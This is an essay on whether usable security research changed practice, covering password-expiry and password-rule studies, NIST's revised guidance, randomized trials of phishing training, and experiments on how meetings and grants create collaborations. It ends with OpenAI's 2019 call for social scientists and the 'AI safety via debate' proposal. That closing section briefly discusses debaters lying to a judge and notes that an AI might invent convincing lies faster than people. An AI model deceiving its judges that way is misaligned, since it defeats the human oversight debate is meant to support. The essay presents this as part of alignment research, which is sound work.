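No one seems to have measured how many behavioral scientists SaTC and RISCS each brought into security and how many stayed. A first count for SaTC would be fairly easy. NSF required the title of every social science proposal to begin with a code, originally "SBES," so a researcher could identify the funded projects and look up their leaders' earlier publications. A project leader with no earlier work on security who was still publishing on it five years after the grant ended would count as a recruit. To estimate how many of these recruits NSF was responsible for, the researcher would also have to track social scientists who applied and narrowly missed out on grants, which would require access to NSF's records.

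## Effects on practice in password rules and phishing training

Passwords and phishing are good places to check whether usable security research changed anything outside universities, because almost every large employer sets password rules and many train staff to spot phishing, the fraudulent messages that trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password. Research on passwords helped to change the US government's official advice. The phishing training that researchers developed became a large industry, but it made very little difference in the best trials.

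### Forced password changes

For decades, employers commonly required staff to change their passwords every few months. The rule made some sense when computers were slow and an attacker might need months to guess a password. Administrators also expected the change to shut out anyone who had already stolen a password.

*The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) seems to be the first study to measure whether password expiration works. It starts from Adams and Sasse's 1999 questionnaire, in which half of the respondents said they linked their passwords through a common element. The questionnaire couldn't show how many of these links were as easy to guess as the one in name1, name2, name3.

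The University of North Carolina, where all three researchers worked, required a new password every three months. Each password needed at least eight characters, including a letter, a digit and a symbol, and nobody could reuse one within a year. The university gave the researchers 51,141 hashes from 10,374 closed accounts. A hash is a scrambled version of a password, which a computer stores instead of the password. An attacker can't simply unscramble a hash, but can scramble a guess and see whether the two match. After months of guessing, the researchers had usable password histories for 7,752 accounts.

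The researchers then wrote a program that takes an old password and tries small edits, such as raising a digit by one, doubling a symbol or replacing "s" with "$". Their main list had 534 edits, and the program could apply up to three in a row. They trained it on four-fifths of the accounts to learn which edits to try first, and tested it on the rest.

The program worked out a later password from an earlier one in 41% of accounts, taking less than three seconds on average. This speed assumes the attacker can make unlimited guesses, for example against a stolen encrypted file. A login page usually locks after a few wrong guesses. Even so, five guesses were enough for 13% of accounts, and ten for 18%.

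One of the paper's sample passwords shows how this happens. Suppose an employee's password is "tar!heel1", which satisfies the university's rules on length and characters. Three months later the employee changes it to "tar!heel2", which satisfies them too. A thief who has the old password and tries raising the last digit gets in on the first guess. A thief who knows only that the password has nine characters, each from the 94 on a standard keyboard, faces

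$$94^9 \approx 5.7 \times 10^{17}$$

possibilities, which would take about 18 years to try at a billion guesses per second. (A sensible thief would try words first and finish much sooner, but would still need far more than one guess.) A stricter rule might not help. One policy listed in *How Good LLM-Generated Password Policies Are?* (2025) requires a new password to contain at least one character that the old one lacked. The "2" is enough.

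The 41% covers only accounts for which the researchers had already cracked a suitable password, so it may be too high for the university as a whole. If the program had failed on every account they left out, it would still have succeeded on about 31% of the total. But the later password was often several changes away from the earlier one, which should have made it harder for the program to guess.

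Forced changes therefore kept out more than half of these attackers. This benefit was smaller than administrators had assumed, and forced changes do nothing against a thief who does all the damage on the first day. The researchers couldn't tell whether expiry also led people to choose weaker passwords, because they had no similar system without expiry for comparison.

Choosing strong passwords gave only limited protection. Zhang and colleagues sorted accounts into fifths by password strength, using a formula from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidelines for US federal agencies. The program succeeded on 54% of accounts in the weakest fifth, 22% in the next, and 40–44% in each of the three strongest. They suggest, but didn't test, that people who have worked hard on a good password don't want to do it again three months later.

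### Required symbols

Carnegie Mellon researchers, some of them in its NSF-funded doctoral program, studied the other common rule, that a password must mix different kinds of characters. In 2011 Saranga Komanduri and colleagues recruited more than 5,000 people online, had each create a password under one of several rules, and invited them back two days later to log in. One rule required eight characters with upper and lower case, a digit and a symbol, and excluded dictionary words. Another required 16 characters and nothing else. The 16-character passwords were less predictable, and people found them easier to use.

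In 2012, Patrick Gage Kelley and colleagues used several guessing programs to simulate attacks on 12,000 passwords created under seven sets of rules. Passwords created under the 16-character rule were the most resistant to an attacker who could make an enormous number of guesses.

The eight-character rule adds less security than expected because people satisfy it in similar ways. Someone who would have chosen "password" puts the capital at the front and the digit and symbol at the end, giving "Password1!". An attacker who knows this habit needs few extra guesses. *System Password Security* (2025) summarizes similar reasoning from NIST that complexity rules can make passwords more predictable.

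The participants invented passwords for an imaginary email account, so they may have taken less care than usual. The Carnegie Mellon group later got permission to analyze the real passwords of about 25,000 people at a university. These resembled passwords from online studies more than they resembled passwords leaked from low-value websites, so the experiments are a reasonable though imperfect guide to behavior.

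### NIST's change of advice

By 2016 there was enough evidence for *Revisiting Password Rules* (Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2016) to question whether several standard rules, including those against reusing passwords and writing them down, protected accounts against real attacks. That year Lorrie Cranor, the founder of SOUPS, was chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. She used the North Carolina results in a public article urging organizations to reconsider forced password changes.

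NIST dropped the old rules on password composition and scheduled changes in 2017, and its new guidelines advised against both. Users still had to change a password if there was evidence of a breach. The guidelines set a minimum length of eight characters and called for systems to check new passwords against a list of common and compromised ones. The 2025 revision turned the advice against the old rules into prohibitions, replacing "should not" with "shall not." It also raised the minimum to 15 characters where a password is the only protection.

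The 2017 guidelines cite the Carnegie Mellon experiments in their discussion of password strength. This is much better evidence of influence than UCL's claim about BT, because it links particular studies to a particular rule. But NIST might have changed its advice anyway. Criminals had leaked millions of real passwords by then, and computer scientists who attacked the leaked lists found the same predictable habits. The Carnegie Mellon studies also compared rules under controlled conditions and gathered evidence on how people coped with them. They probably made NIST's decision easier and may have hastened it.

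Organizations have only partly followed NIST's guidance. Kevin Lee and colleagues at Princeton reported in 2022 that 45% of 120 leading English-language websites still required particular kinds of characters. For *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities of Password Update* (2025), Krause, Suray and colleagues opened accounts on 111 popular sites and changed and reset the passwords. They found that 67% of sites stated a composition policy during password changes and 74% did so during resets. These figures are weak evidence about compliance, because a site could count by stating only a minimum length, which NIST wants. A few sites still made passwords expire, and some enforced different policies for changes and resets.

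Both studies looked at public websites, but forced password changes were mostly a workplace rule, and nobody seems to have a good count of how many employers have dropped them. The old advice also still appears in research papers such as *Password Strength Detection via Machine Learning* (2025), which recommends an expiry timeline.

It is also unclear how many break-ins the new advice has prevented. The evidence for it covers how easily attackers can guess passwords and how much trouble the rules cause. This evidence is enough to justify dropping a burdensome rule with a small benefit, but it doesn't show that accounts became safer.

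### From a game to an industry

Carnegie Mellon's work on phishing began with similar experiments. Anti-Phishing Phil, a game that the university's usable security laboratory presented at SOUPS in 2007, teaches players to recognize fraudulent web addresses and look for warning signs in the browser. According to Consumer Action's *Anti-Phishing Phil* (2007), NSF's Cyber Trust program helped pay for it. The researchers gave people 15 minutes with the game, a tutorial or existing training materials, and tested them before and after. Those who played the game were best at identifying fraudulent sites. The experiment showed that the game could teach the skill, but each group had only 14 people and the second test came right after the training, so it couldn't show whether anyone would use the skill at work months later.

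The same group developed a second method, embedded training. An organization sends its own staff fake phishing emails, and anyone who clicks goes straight to a page explaining the mistake. The researchers took the idea from learning science, which suggests that people learn best by doing something and getting immediate feedback.

Kumaraguru, Acquisti and colleagues (2008) acknowledged in *Lessons From a Real World Evaluation of Anti Phishing Training* that laboratory results might not carry over. They tested the method at a Portuguese company and reported that the laboratory findings held up. A larger trial followed with 515 people. Kirlappos and Sasse, in *Security Education against Phishing*, report that 17.5% of participants still entered personal details on simulated phishing sites after 28 days, despite repeated training, compared with 40.1% in a control condition before the study. These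 figures come from different dates, so the large apparent improvement is not a fair measure of the training's effect. A fair comparison would send the same email to trained and untrained people on the same day.

Others adopted the training quickly. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, worked with Carnegie Mellon on a short training page to replace phishing sites that had been taken down. Kumaraguru (2009) reported that banks, internet providers, online merchants and government organizations were using it. By then, Carnegie Mellon professors Cranor, Jason Hong and Norman Sadeh had founded Wombat Security Technologies to sell training to employers. Acquisti contributed to the technology the company licensed.

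In 2018 the security company Proofpoint bought Wombat for $225 million. Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *Proofpoint Acquires CMU spinoff Wombat Security for $225 Million*, calls simulated phishing the "de facto industry standard" and credits the founders with showing that it could drastically reduce susceptibility to phishing. The work was very influential by the usual measures. The game's paper is the third most cited in the history of SOUPS, according to Chen and Yan, and few academic ideas about security have reached so many workplaces.

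### The trial at UC San Diego Health

The most informative test of phishing training took place at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzed eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. The hospital had randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. In four groups, employees who clicked a link in one of the emails saw a training page. The pages were either static or interactive, and gave either general advice or advice about that particular email. The control group saw only an error message. The hospital used ten different emails and also randomized their order.

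Training reduced clicking only slightly. Averaged over the ten emails, the control group clicked 13.8% of the time and the training groups 12.0%, a difference of about 1.7 percentage points before rounding. Which email people received affected the click rate far more than whether they had been trained.

| Subject of the email | Control group clicked | Training groups clicked (average) |
|---|---|---|
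| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Change to vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked a phishing link at least once. Hundreds of employees who had avoided the first seven emails fell for the eighth, so people who pass one test may still need training.

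The hospital also made everyone complete a separate security course each year. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had taken it and how often they clicked phishing links. Because this part of the study had no untrained group, the comparison would miss an effect that never faded, but earlier research suggests that such knowledge fades within months.

The embedded training result is more reliable because assignment was random. It may slightly understate the benefit, because some people in the control group probably guessed from the error page that they had clicked on something suspicious. The study also counted clicks rather than stolen passwords, and not everyone who clicks enters a password.

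Earlier randomized trials had also been discouraging. Ho and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Deanna Caputo and colleagues that found no significant benefit from training. In a 15-month study of 14,000 employees, Daniele Lain and colleagues found that people who received embedded training clicked on phishing emails more often than people who received none. A later study by Lain's group found that training helped slightly, but emails warning of consequences for future failures worked just as well. Training may therefore help mainly by reminding people about phishing, rather than through what it teaches.

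Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested giving the training first. A financial technology company assigned 12,511 employees to a lecture, a lecture with interactive exercises, or no training, then sent each of them one simulated phishing email. Neither kind of training made a significant difference, but the title slightly overstates the result. Only 462 people were in the untrained group, so with click rates around 10%, chance could move the comparison by almost three percentage points in either direction. The study would probably have detected a halving of clicks, but it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in San Diego.

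### Why the laboratory gave better results

People in laboratory studies pay attention to training because that is what they came to do. But at UC San Diego Health, more than half of training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Whitten and Tygar's 1999 explanation applies here too, since protection is a secondary goal for people who are trying to get through their email.

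Embedded training also reaches few people. In a typical month, about 10% of the hospital's staff clicked a simulated phishing link, so for every 1,000 employees, about 100 saw a training page and 24 finished it. Even an excellent lesson couldn't do much for the organization when so few people finish it.

This is only part of the explanation, because the employees in Rozema and Davis's study had to complete their training before the test. Time may explain some of the rest, since the employees received their test email up to three months after training, while the players of Anti-Phishing Phil took their test immediately. Ho and colleagues cite research in which people scored better on security quizzes after training, but four or five months later scored no better than they had before it.

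Some early workplace studies also lacked a proper control group. Ho and colleagues make this criticism of the Portuguese study, which compared people's performance over time. If the later emails are easier to spot, clicks will fall even when nobody has learned anything.

### The case for training

Training companies report much larger improvements. Campus Technology's *Training Cuts Phishing Success* (2018) gives figures from KnowBe4, which also supplied the annual course in San Diego. Before training, 27% of staff in education were likely to fall for a simulated attack. After a year of training, they were 88% less likely to. KnowBe4 drew on a database of more than six million users but had no untrained group for comparison. In the hospital's control group, the login email drew about 89% fewer clicks than the vacation email. At those rates, an organization that sent the vacation email in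 January and the login email in December would see a similar drop without any training.

A better defense of training is that small effects add up. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. Even if its defenses were 99.9% effective, about 15,000 malicious emails could still arrive. If each reached one employee and was as convincing as the average simulated email, training would prevent about 250 clicks a month. About 1,800 would remain, and a single click can be enough for an attacker. Ho and colleagues think the money would probably do more good spent on technical protections, such as password managers that refuse to fill in a password on the wrong website.

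Trainers could also argue that employers have been using the wrong kind of training. Among hospital staff assigned interactive pages, those who had finished a session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than those who hadn't. Ho and colleagues see this as some sign of real learning, because finishing a static page brought no such benefit. If careful people were simply more likely to finish, they argue, staff who finished static pages should also have clicked less. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people finished the general interactive page only half as often as the general static one, so those who did finish it may have been a more careful group.

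Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, also found that the design of training pages may matter. They analyzed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one email, and so saw a training page, clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Much of this gap reflected lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those differences, they estimated that a click followed by training still raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Pages that appealed to emotion or explained how to report a suspicious email largely removed this effect, while pages that marked up the warning signs in the email made it slightly worse. But everyone who clicked saw a page, and each page went with a different email, so the effect of the page is hard to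 separate from that of the email. An employer could settle the question by assigning the pages at random.

Staff sometimes report a phishing email before anyone clicks on it, which is another reason not to give up on them entirely. This happened in 36–55% of the combinations of email and training group that Rozema and Davis examined. An organization that acts on the first report could protect everyone else. However, training didn't make people report significantly sooner.

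### Who could run the tests and act on them

Password researchers could easily check their results, since a program either guesses the next password or doesn't. The North Carolina team needed only old data from closed accounts, which the university could provide at little risk. NIST, which had nothing to sell, could then change the official rule. Employers had a reason to follow the new rule, because passwords that never expire mean fewer calls to the help desk.

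Phishing researchers could count clicks just as easily, but the count means little without an untrained group facing the same emails. Such a comparison requires an employer willing to leave thousands of people untrained for months. UC San Diego Health did this as part of a project to improve its own training. The company in Rozema and Davis's study had to train most of its staff each year to comply with regulations, which is why the control group was so small. Training companies have access to far more employees and could run such trials routinely, but they have little to gain from a result like San Diego's.

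By the time of the large trials, regulators had also committed to security training. American health care rules require it, and the Department of Health and Human Services recommends monthly simulated phishing for medium and large health care organizations. A hospital that cut back because of the San Diego results would have to explain to its auditors and insurers why it departed from that recommendation.

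## Experiments on whether meetings and grants create new collaborations

UC San Diego Health was able to measure how little its phishing training helped because it left some employees untrained for comparison. Nobody seems to have tested a security workshop that way, but researchers in medicine, political science and other fields have used comparison groups to study meetings. They found that meetings change who works with whom, but the effects are modest and strongest among people who already work on similar problems.

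### Finding a fair comparison

Some of the partnerships that form after a meeting would have formed anyway. Organizers can account for this by assigning people to rooms at random, so that people who share a room are on average no better matched than people who don't. If people who shared a room then team up more often, and the difference is too large to be chance, sharing the room caused it.

A canceled meeting can serve the same purpose if the cause of the cancellation has nothing to do with the participants. Researchers can use the printed program to see who would have met, and compare those people with participants in a similar meeting that went ahead.

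To test whether grants create new collaborations, researchers can compare applicants just above the funding cutoff with those just below it. Suppose a funder ranks 100 proposals and can pay for 20. Reviewers can barely tell the twentieth from the twenty-first, so the applicants on either side of the cutoff should be similar in everything except the money. If those who narrowly won later do more work with other disciplines than those who narrowly lost, the grant is probably the reason. This method only measures the effect on borderline applicants, and a single small program has few of them.

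### Ninety minutes in the same room

The best evidence on meetings comes from a grant competition that Harvard Medical School let researchers redesign as an experiment, described in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* by Boudreau, Brady and colleagues. The school offered up to $800,000 for new medical uses of advanced imaging, at $50,000 a project. To apply, people had to attend one of three identical evening events in early 2012, and 402 did.

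The organizers randomly assigned each person to one of four rooms on the night. In each room, half the participants stood beside posters of their ideas for 45 minutes while the other half walked around, and then they swapped. Afterward, everyone received a booklet with the posters and contact details from all three nights. People in different rooms could therefore still find each other, but they had missed the chance to talk during the 90-minute session. Applications were due about five weeks later, and each needed at least two people.

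Of the 6,702 pairs who had shared a room, 19 applied together, compared with 33 of the 19,962 pairs who came on the same night but sat in different rooms. Boudreau and colleagues put the increase in a pair's chance of applying together at about 75%, from 0.16% to 0.28%. At the rate for different rooms, about 11 of the 19 pairs would have applied together anyway, so the shared rooms produced roughly eight extra pairs over three evenings.

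With numbers this small, luck could explain much of the difference. Boudreau and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 112%, but their basic estimate is significant only at the 10% level. An interval calculated from that estimate's standard error would run from a little below zero to about 160%. The experiment is good evidence that meeting face to face helps, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

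Most applicants didn't need the evening to find a partner, since 148 of the 224 applications included only one person who had attended. Reviewers gave similar scores to applications from pairs who had shared a room and pairs who hadn't, so there is no sign that sharing a room led to better proposals.

To find out whether the pairs went on to do research together after applying, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, followed 306 of the participants for six years and counted their joint publications. On average, pairs who had shared a room published no more together than pairs who hadn't. But a few prolific pairs make the average very noisy, so the data are still consistent with an increase of around two-thirds.

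### A conference that never met

In 2012 the American Political Science Association canceled its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to start, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, de Leon and McQuillin used the program, which the association had already published, to find out what happened to people who would have met there.

They compared participants with those at the Midwest Political Science Association's meeting, a similar conference held each April, and used both conferences' programs from 2009 to 2012. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at the unaffected conference from the change at the canceled one:

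$$\text{effect} = (A_{2012} - A_{\text{before}}) - (M_{2012} - M_{\text{before}})$$

Here $A$ and $M$ are the shares of participants at the American and Midwest meetings who later wrote a paper with someone else on the same program. Suppose the share fell from 16% to 13% for the canceled American meeting and from 14% to 13% for the Midwest one. Political scientists in general would then have become one percentage point less likely to write with a fellow participant, and the cancellation would account for the other two points of the American decline.

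The actual estimate, which also adjusts for each person's record, was a drop of 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* reports the same result as a rise from 13.2% to 15.6% when a conference takes place, an increase of 18%. By a simpler calculation, there were 76 fewer pairs of co-authors.

Campos and colleagues excluded co-authors who were already presenting a paper together, as well as papers published soon after the conference, which were probably almost finished beforehand. Their result is therefore much more informative than the SOUPS co-authorship network, where everyone had finished a joint paper before arriving.

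Participants in the canceled meeting may have found other collaborators instead. They wrote somewhat fewer papers with one another and somewhat more with other people, though neither change was statistically significant, and their total output didn't clearly fall. Holding the meeting might therefore have mostly changed whom people worked with, without adding much research.

Working with a different partner can still lead to better research. Joint papers by people on the program of the canceled meeting appeared in journals ranked about five places lower, out of 149, than joint papers from meetings that took place. The difference is small, but it is one of the few signs in these studies that a meeting improved the work itself.

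The study covers one cancellation in one discipline. About 31% of the people in the data appear only as co-authors of a paper and may never have planned to attend, so including them probably makes the estimate too low. The association's job interviews were also canceled, and some young researchers may have ended up in different departments as a result. Campos and colleagues looked for this effect and found little sign of it.

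### Small groups at Scialog

People at large conferences mostly meet by chance. Chance plays a much smaller role at Scialogs, three-day meetings run by the Research Corporation for Science Advancement, an American foundation. About 50 early-career scientists attend each one. The organizers assign them to discussion groups, some of about ten people and others of three or four. On the last day, the participants form teams and write proposals, and the foundation funds a handful of the proposals.

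Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues (2021), in *Catalyzing collaborations*, analyzed the first meeting in each of four series. They assumed that people in a group speak for equal amounts of time, so that two people in a session of $T$ minutes with $N$ participants get

$$I = \frac{2T}{N}$$

minutes of effective contact. By this measure, 15 minutes in a group of four is worth as much as 45 minutes in a group of 12. Pairs who later wrote a proposal together had 63% more contact than pairs who didn't.

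That could simply mean the organizers were good at putting compatible people together, but Zajdela and colleagues were able to test this for one of the meetings. The software that assigned its groups had also produced many other schedules that scored about as well, and the researchers combined the best of these into 2,500 schedules that the organizers could just as easily have used. If contact made no difference, the pairs who teamed up should have had as much contact under a typical alternative as under the real schedule. They had more contact under the real schedule in over 99% of cases.

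Among pairs of strangers, the odds of writing a proposal together were 0.15 for those who had shared a small group and 0.017 for those who hadn't but would have under one of the alternatives. Sharing a small group therefore multiplied the odds by almost nine.

This ninefold effect is far larger than Harvard's 75%, but it describes only who teamed up with whom. Almost everyone at a Scialog has come to join a team, and each person can join only a few, so someone who hadn't shared a small group with one future partner would probably have found another. The number of teams might have been much the same under any schedule. Contact also had no significant effect on whether a proposal won money.

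Small groups may matter even more for larger teams. Zajdela and Landry (2026), in *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*, found that only 52 of the more than 113,000 possible groups of three at the same meetings wrote a proposal. Spending half an hour together in a group of three was associated with 22 times higher odds of writing one, but the estimated chance was still only about one in 900. Zajdela and Landry don't regard this as causal evidence because they didn't compare the meetings with alternative schedules.

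The pandemic forced Scialog online. Northwestern University's *Are conferences worth the time and money* (2022) quotes Zajdela calling this a "rare natural experiment." It is a weaker one than the hurricane because the pandemic disrupted everyone's research at the same time. *Face-to-face or face-to-screen* (2024) uses data on more than 12,000 pairs of scientists at small conferences, but the pairs came from only five virtual and four in-person meetings, which is a small sample for comparing the two formats.

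### What a 50-person workshop would add

The Harvard figures allow a rough estimate for a workshop the size of the one on Security and Human Behavior. Fifty people make

$$\frac{50 \times 49}{2} = 1{,}225$$

pairs. If each pair has a 0.16% chance of starting a project together anyway, about two pairs will do so without a workshop. A 75% increase adds

$$1{,}225 \times 0.0016 \times 0.75 \approx 1.5$$

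pairs. With the confidence interval that Boudreau and colleagues report, the answer could be anywhere from 0.1 to 2.2.

Organizers who want to connect disciplines should count only pairs of people from different fields. A meeting of 25 computer scientists and 25 social scientists has 625 such pairs.

| Pairs counted | Chance without a workshop | Partnerships without a workshop | Extra partnerships at 75% |
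|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,225 | 0.16% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 625 mixed pairs | 0.16% | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 625 mixed pairs | 1% | 6.3 | 4.7 |

The last row uses the made-up rate of one in 100 from the earlier discussion of that workshop. The gain is much bigger only because this rate assumes that these people were already likely to find one another. Guests who have spent years working across disciplines might have a rate that high, but outsiders surely wouldn't, and the 75% might not hold for them either.

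Two days of talks and meals should lead to more collaborations than 90 minutes of posters. The Harvard comparison also doesn't count anything that people in different rooms gained from attending the same evening. But everyone at Harvard had a grant to apply for and a deadline five weeks away. A workshop that offers no funding might produce many good conversations but fewer projects.

How often pairs collaborate depends heavily on the setting. At one Scialog meeting with 50 early-career scientists, 4.6% of pairs, or about 56, wrote a proposal together. At the Harvard baseline rate, two pairs would have. Organizers can get many joint proposals by asking for them on the last day and offering to fund some, but they shouldn't assume every pair has formed a lasting partnership.

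If a 50-person workshop cost $50,000 and produced 1.5 extra pairs, each extra pair would cost about $33,000. That is cheap if one pair starts a ten-year research program, but expensive if the pairs only write an application. This calculation leaves out anything people may learn at the workshop that improves their existing work.

### Partners from different fields

The averages don't show a result that is important for recruitment. The Harvard evenings drew specialists in many kinds of disease, and we can calculate from the published percentages how many of the 52 pairs came from the same clinical area.

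| | Applied together after sharing a room | Applied together from different rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Same clinical area | 11 of about 820 pairs (1.3%) | 9 of about 2,380 pairs (0.4%) |
| Different clinical areas | 8 of about 5,880 pairs (0.14%) | 24 of about 17,590 pairs (0.14%) |

The whole effect of sharing a room came from people who already studied the same kind of disease, with no visible difference for people in different areas. Boudreau and colleagues' own model gives a smaller rise for pairs in the same area, from 0.35% to 0.94%. A similar pattern appeared in political science, where a conference roughly doubled the chance of a joint paper between people on the same broad theme of the program.

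On a pessimistic reading, the extra 1.5 pairs in the worked example would mostly be two computer scientists or two psychologists. But people who use different methods can still share a problem. The Harvard competition needed both imaging experts and doctors who treat patients, and sharing a room seems to have helped those mixed pairs about as much as it helped others. Nine of the mixed pairs that shared a room (0.27%) applied together, compared with 0.16% of mixed pairs from different rooms. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that an expert in brain scans and a neurologist share a problem to work on, while a neurologist and a skin specialist may not.

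For security, this favors a workshop on one problem over a broad one, as several participants at the first Workshop on Security and Human Behavior had wanted. A psychologist who studies memory and an engineer who designs login systems could both contribute to a workshop on passwords.

The six-year follow-up gives some further support to the idea that partial overlap is best. Lane and colleagues estimated that talking at the symposium led to about 1.2 more joint papers for pairs whose clinical areas partly overlapped, such as a neurologist and someone working on both neurology and hormones. Pairs with no overlap gained almost nothing, and pairs in exactly the same area published about one paper fewer. But only 1.9% of the pairs had a partial overlap, and the 95% interval for their gain runs from −0.2 to 2.6. Strangely, same-area pairs also applied together more often after sharing a room and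 then published less. They may have lost interest or become rivals, or the estimates may be unreliable.

Some evidence suggests that repeated contact helps people collaborate across larger gaps between fields. Marginal Revolution's *Lower travel costs boost scientific collaboration* (2018) quotes a study by Christian Catalini and colleagues, who used a fall in travel costs as a natural experiment. When travel became cheaper, chemists did more projects that combined knowledge from different sub-fields, and more projects that were novel or of higher quality. Cheaper travel lets two people meet repeatedly, unlike a single workshop. Still, two chemists from different sub-fields have far more in common than a chemist and an economist.

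The closest test of an event designed to mix disciplines had disappointing results. In *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention*, Hawk, Murphy and colleagues (2023) tested "Innovation Labs." Britain's EPSRC, which later helped fund the cybersecurity research institute, had helped develop the format in 2003. The 95 people selected for the trial were early-career researchers from fields including psychology, statistics, nursing and surgery. About half attended a five-day residential lab on either opioid misuse or lasting healthy habits, and the rest carried on as usual.

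The labs look successful if we ignore the control group. The participants formed 12 teams, seven of which applied for and received a little money to continue. Of the 35 participants who answered a survey on the lab's last day, 27 agreed it had met its goal of forming new collaborations across disciplines. Workshop organizers usually have only this kind of evidence, and the organizers of the security workshop offer something similar.

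The labs look much less effective when compared with the control group. Hawk and colleagues counted each person's co-authors in the 18 months before and after the event, leaving out the months closest to it. The number grew by about the same amount in both groups. Lab participants reported more grant applications, but the researchers had counted missing answers as zero, and more people in the control group had stopped answering. Among people with complete data, the difference wasn't significant. Participants' own ratings of the labs also fell over the following year.

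Such labs could still be useful. The trial was too small to detect a modest effect, and a new interdisciplinary team might need more than 21 months to publish. Counting all co-authors also misses some new collaborations, since a surgeon who replaces one surgical colleague with a psychologist has the same number as before. But the teams formed at the labs clearly didn't produce many joint papers. Hawk and colleagues suspect that the teams needed more help after the event, including substantial funding.

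### Paying people to change direction

Introducing researchers to each other is cheap compared with persuading them to work on a new subject. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated the cost of getting American medical researchers to change direction. The National Institutes of Health sometimes sets money aside for a particular topic, and Myers studied how scientists' responses varied with how close their work was to that topic. He found that even a small change of direction took substantial funding. The extra cost may have been worthwhile, since the targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists.

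Myers studied moves within medical research. A psychologist who takes up computer security usually moves further from their earlier work, so the cost per recruit is probably higher, though nobody seems to have measured it. A funder can reduce this cost by choosing problems close to the psychologist's existing work. The National Science Foundation's requirement that security proposals contribute to basic social science may have reduced it in this way.

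Researchers who do move then face reviewers from more than one field. Chen and Yan mention that interdisciplinary research has consistently been less likely to win funding, even though funders say they support it. The finding comes from Lindell Bromham and colleagues (2016), who examined more than 18,000 proposals to the Australian Research Council and found that the further apart a proposal's listed fields were, the less likely it was to be funded.

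This is a correlation, and reviewers' prejudice is only one explanation. Proposals that combine distant fields may be harder to write well, or the applicants may know one of the fields poorly. In later work, Ye Sun and colleagues (2021) analyzed more than 44,000 British research grants and found that researchers with an interdisciplinary record eventually won more funding than specialists. But they looked only at grants that had been awarded, so they couldn't see people who tried to cross disciplines, failed to get funded and gave up. Interdisciplinary proposals could easily face worse odds even if the researchers who persist do well. A newcomer deciding whether to leave psychology would be right to worry about those odds.

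Separate funding for mixed teams removes some of this disadvantage, but funding them doesn't show whether they would have formed anyway. Okraku, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues (2018), in *Using social network analysis to design and evaluate CTSA pilot programs*, describe an experiment at the University of Florida that could test this. They mapped who had published or won grants together, paired similar research communities, and randomly chose one from each pair. In each chosen community, they offered money to two people who hadn't worked together in the previous three years and whose partnership would best connect the rest of the community. The other community in each pair served as a control for what would have happened without the offer.

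A funder that doesn't want to randomize can still estimate the effect of its grants by comparing applicants just above and just below its funding cutoff, provided it keeps track of the people it turned down. The unfunded finalists in the UK AI Security Institute's alignment grants could serve as a comparison group. A useful follow-up would check whether behavioral scientists just below the cutoff still took up alignment research, and whether their work was good.

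## OpenAI's 2019 call for social scientists

Scientists who meet are more likely to start working together if they already study the same kind of problem. In February 2019, two researchers at OpenAI tried to convince social scientists that AI alignment posed the kind of problem they study. Geoffrey Irving told Quanta Magazine that the aim in joining the company in 2017 was "trying to just ask humans what they want" and getting the model to do it. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell argued that this plan depends on how well people answer, which most AI safety researchers were not trained to study.

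### People in place of AI systems

Irving and Askell gave four reasons why people's answers can be wrong. People have biases, such as favoring their own group. They may lack the knowledge a question requires, such as the medicine and law needed to decide whether an injury counts as malpractice. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, need more thought than anyone can give them. And the right answer can depend on the community, as when people decide how much of an investor's money it is fair to return.

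Developers may get better answers from people by changing how they ask the question. For example, people might choose more wisely between A and B after hearing an argument about the choice. The AI systems of 2019 couldn't argue well enough to test this, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the AI's part. Such an experiment would need someone who knew how to run careful experiments on human judgment, such as a psychologist, cognitive scientist or economist, but it would not need an AI or any training in machine learning.

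OpenAI's own informal debate trials showed why it needed social scientists. In one, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about it. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew and, at the end, one pixel chosen by each debater. The honest debater usually won. But a judge could catch the liar by giving each debater 15 seconds to list details, because people find it hard to invent lies that fast. An AI might not find it hard, so an honest win between people could be misleading. In another trial, on theoretical computer science, the judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding.

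### Debate and the person who judges it

The trials were meant to test debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei had proposed the year before in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a person decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. The method should favor honesty if refuting a lie is easier than maintaining it.

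Irving and Askell give the example of an assistant that helps someone choose a vacation. One AI recommends Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The Alaska AI argues that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali AI replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The Alaska AI has no answer, so the judge picks Bali.

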